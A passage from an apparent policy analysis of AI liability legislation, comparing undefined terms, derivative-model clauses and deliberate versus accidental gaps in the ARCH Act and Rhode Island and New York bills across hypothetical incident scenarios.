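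If the two terms mean the same thing, the firm's version may not be a frontier model, because the firm designed it for the single task of running a grid. Then the Act's general liability clause would not apply. The victims would have to use the open-weight clause, which covers harm from any model "derived from" the release, but only if the harm is foreseeable and occurs within five years. The developer could argue that nobody would have expected a utility to put a modified chatbot in charge of a grid.

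If the terms mean different things, the exclusion doesn't stop the firm's version from being a frontier model, and the general clause can apply. The victims could then argue that foreseeability doesn't matter. The developer could still argue that the open-weight clause limits the general one, but that argument is weaker if nobody can tell which models the open-weight clause covers.

Replacing the undefined term with "frontier AI model" is still the right fix, but that change alone would help the developer in this case. The drafter should add that fine-tuning a frontier model for a single task doesn't exclude it from the definition.

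### Telling choices from slips

A drafter borrowing from these texts needs to know which gaps are deliberate, because closing those means winning a political argument. A sponsor can usually correct an oversight without one.

| Gap | Incident | Choice or slip | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act ignores a $40 million loss | Break-in | Choice | The Future of Life Institute's summary limits strict liability to catastrophes |
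| State bills exclude deliberate misuse | Outbreak | Choice | Gu said the 2025 bill targets accidental harm |
| 2025 bills exclude models below 10^26 operations | Break-in, power cut | Choice, now out of date | Both states copied the number from SB 1047, and Rhode Island later dropped it |
| A 8833 has no derivative clause | Power cut | Unclear | New York omitted a clause that Rhode Island had, but still mentioned fine-tuners |
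| A developer may count as its own "user" | Break-in | Slip | It would reward a developer for ignoring a risk it could foresee |
| A $5 million fine-tune fits no definition | Power cut | Slip | The dollar limits don't meet |
| H 8052 uses "covered model" without defining it | Outbreak, power cut | Slip | H 5224 defined the term |
| ARCH Act uses "high-capability AI model" without defining it | Power cut | Slip | It appears inside the definition of another term |

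The choice about small losses is the most explicit. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, "IF" appears in capitals before the condition that the harm be catastrophic.

Courts can correct some drafting errors. A judge could fairly easily read "high-capability" as "frontier", because the term has no other plausible meaning in the Act. The fine-tuning gap is much harder to fill. A judge could make the original developer pay by treating the $5 million copy as a derivative, or make the firm pay by treating it as a new covered model, and the Rhode Island General Assembly's 2025 text doesn't specify which.

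Correcting a drafting error can also make a deliberate choice more harmful. In the outbreak case, the families could contest H 8052's absolute defence because it refers to a "covered model", a term the bill doesn't define. If the sponsors replaced that phrase throughout with "any artificial intelligence model", the families could no longer make that argument, so the same amendment should limit the defences to claims under the bill.
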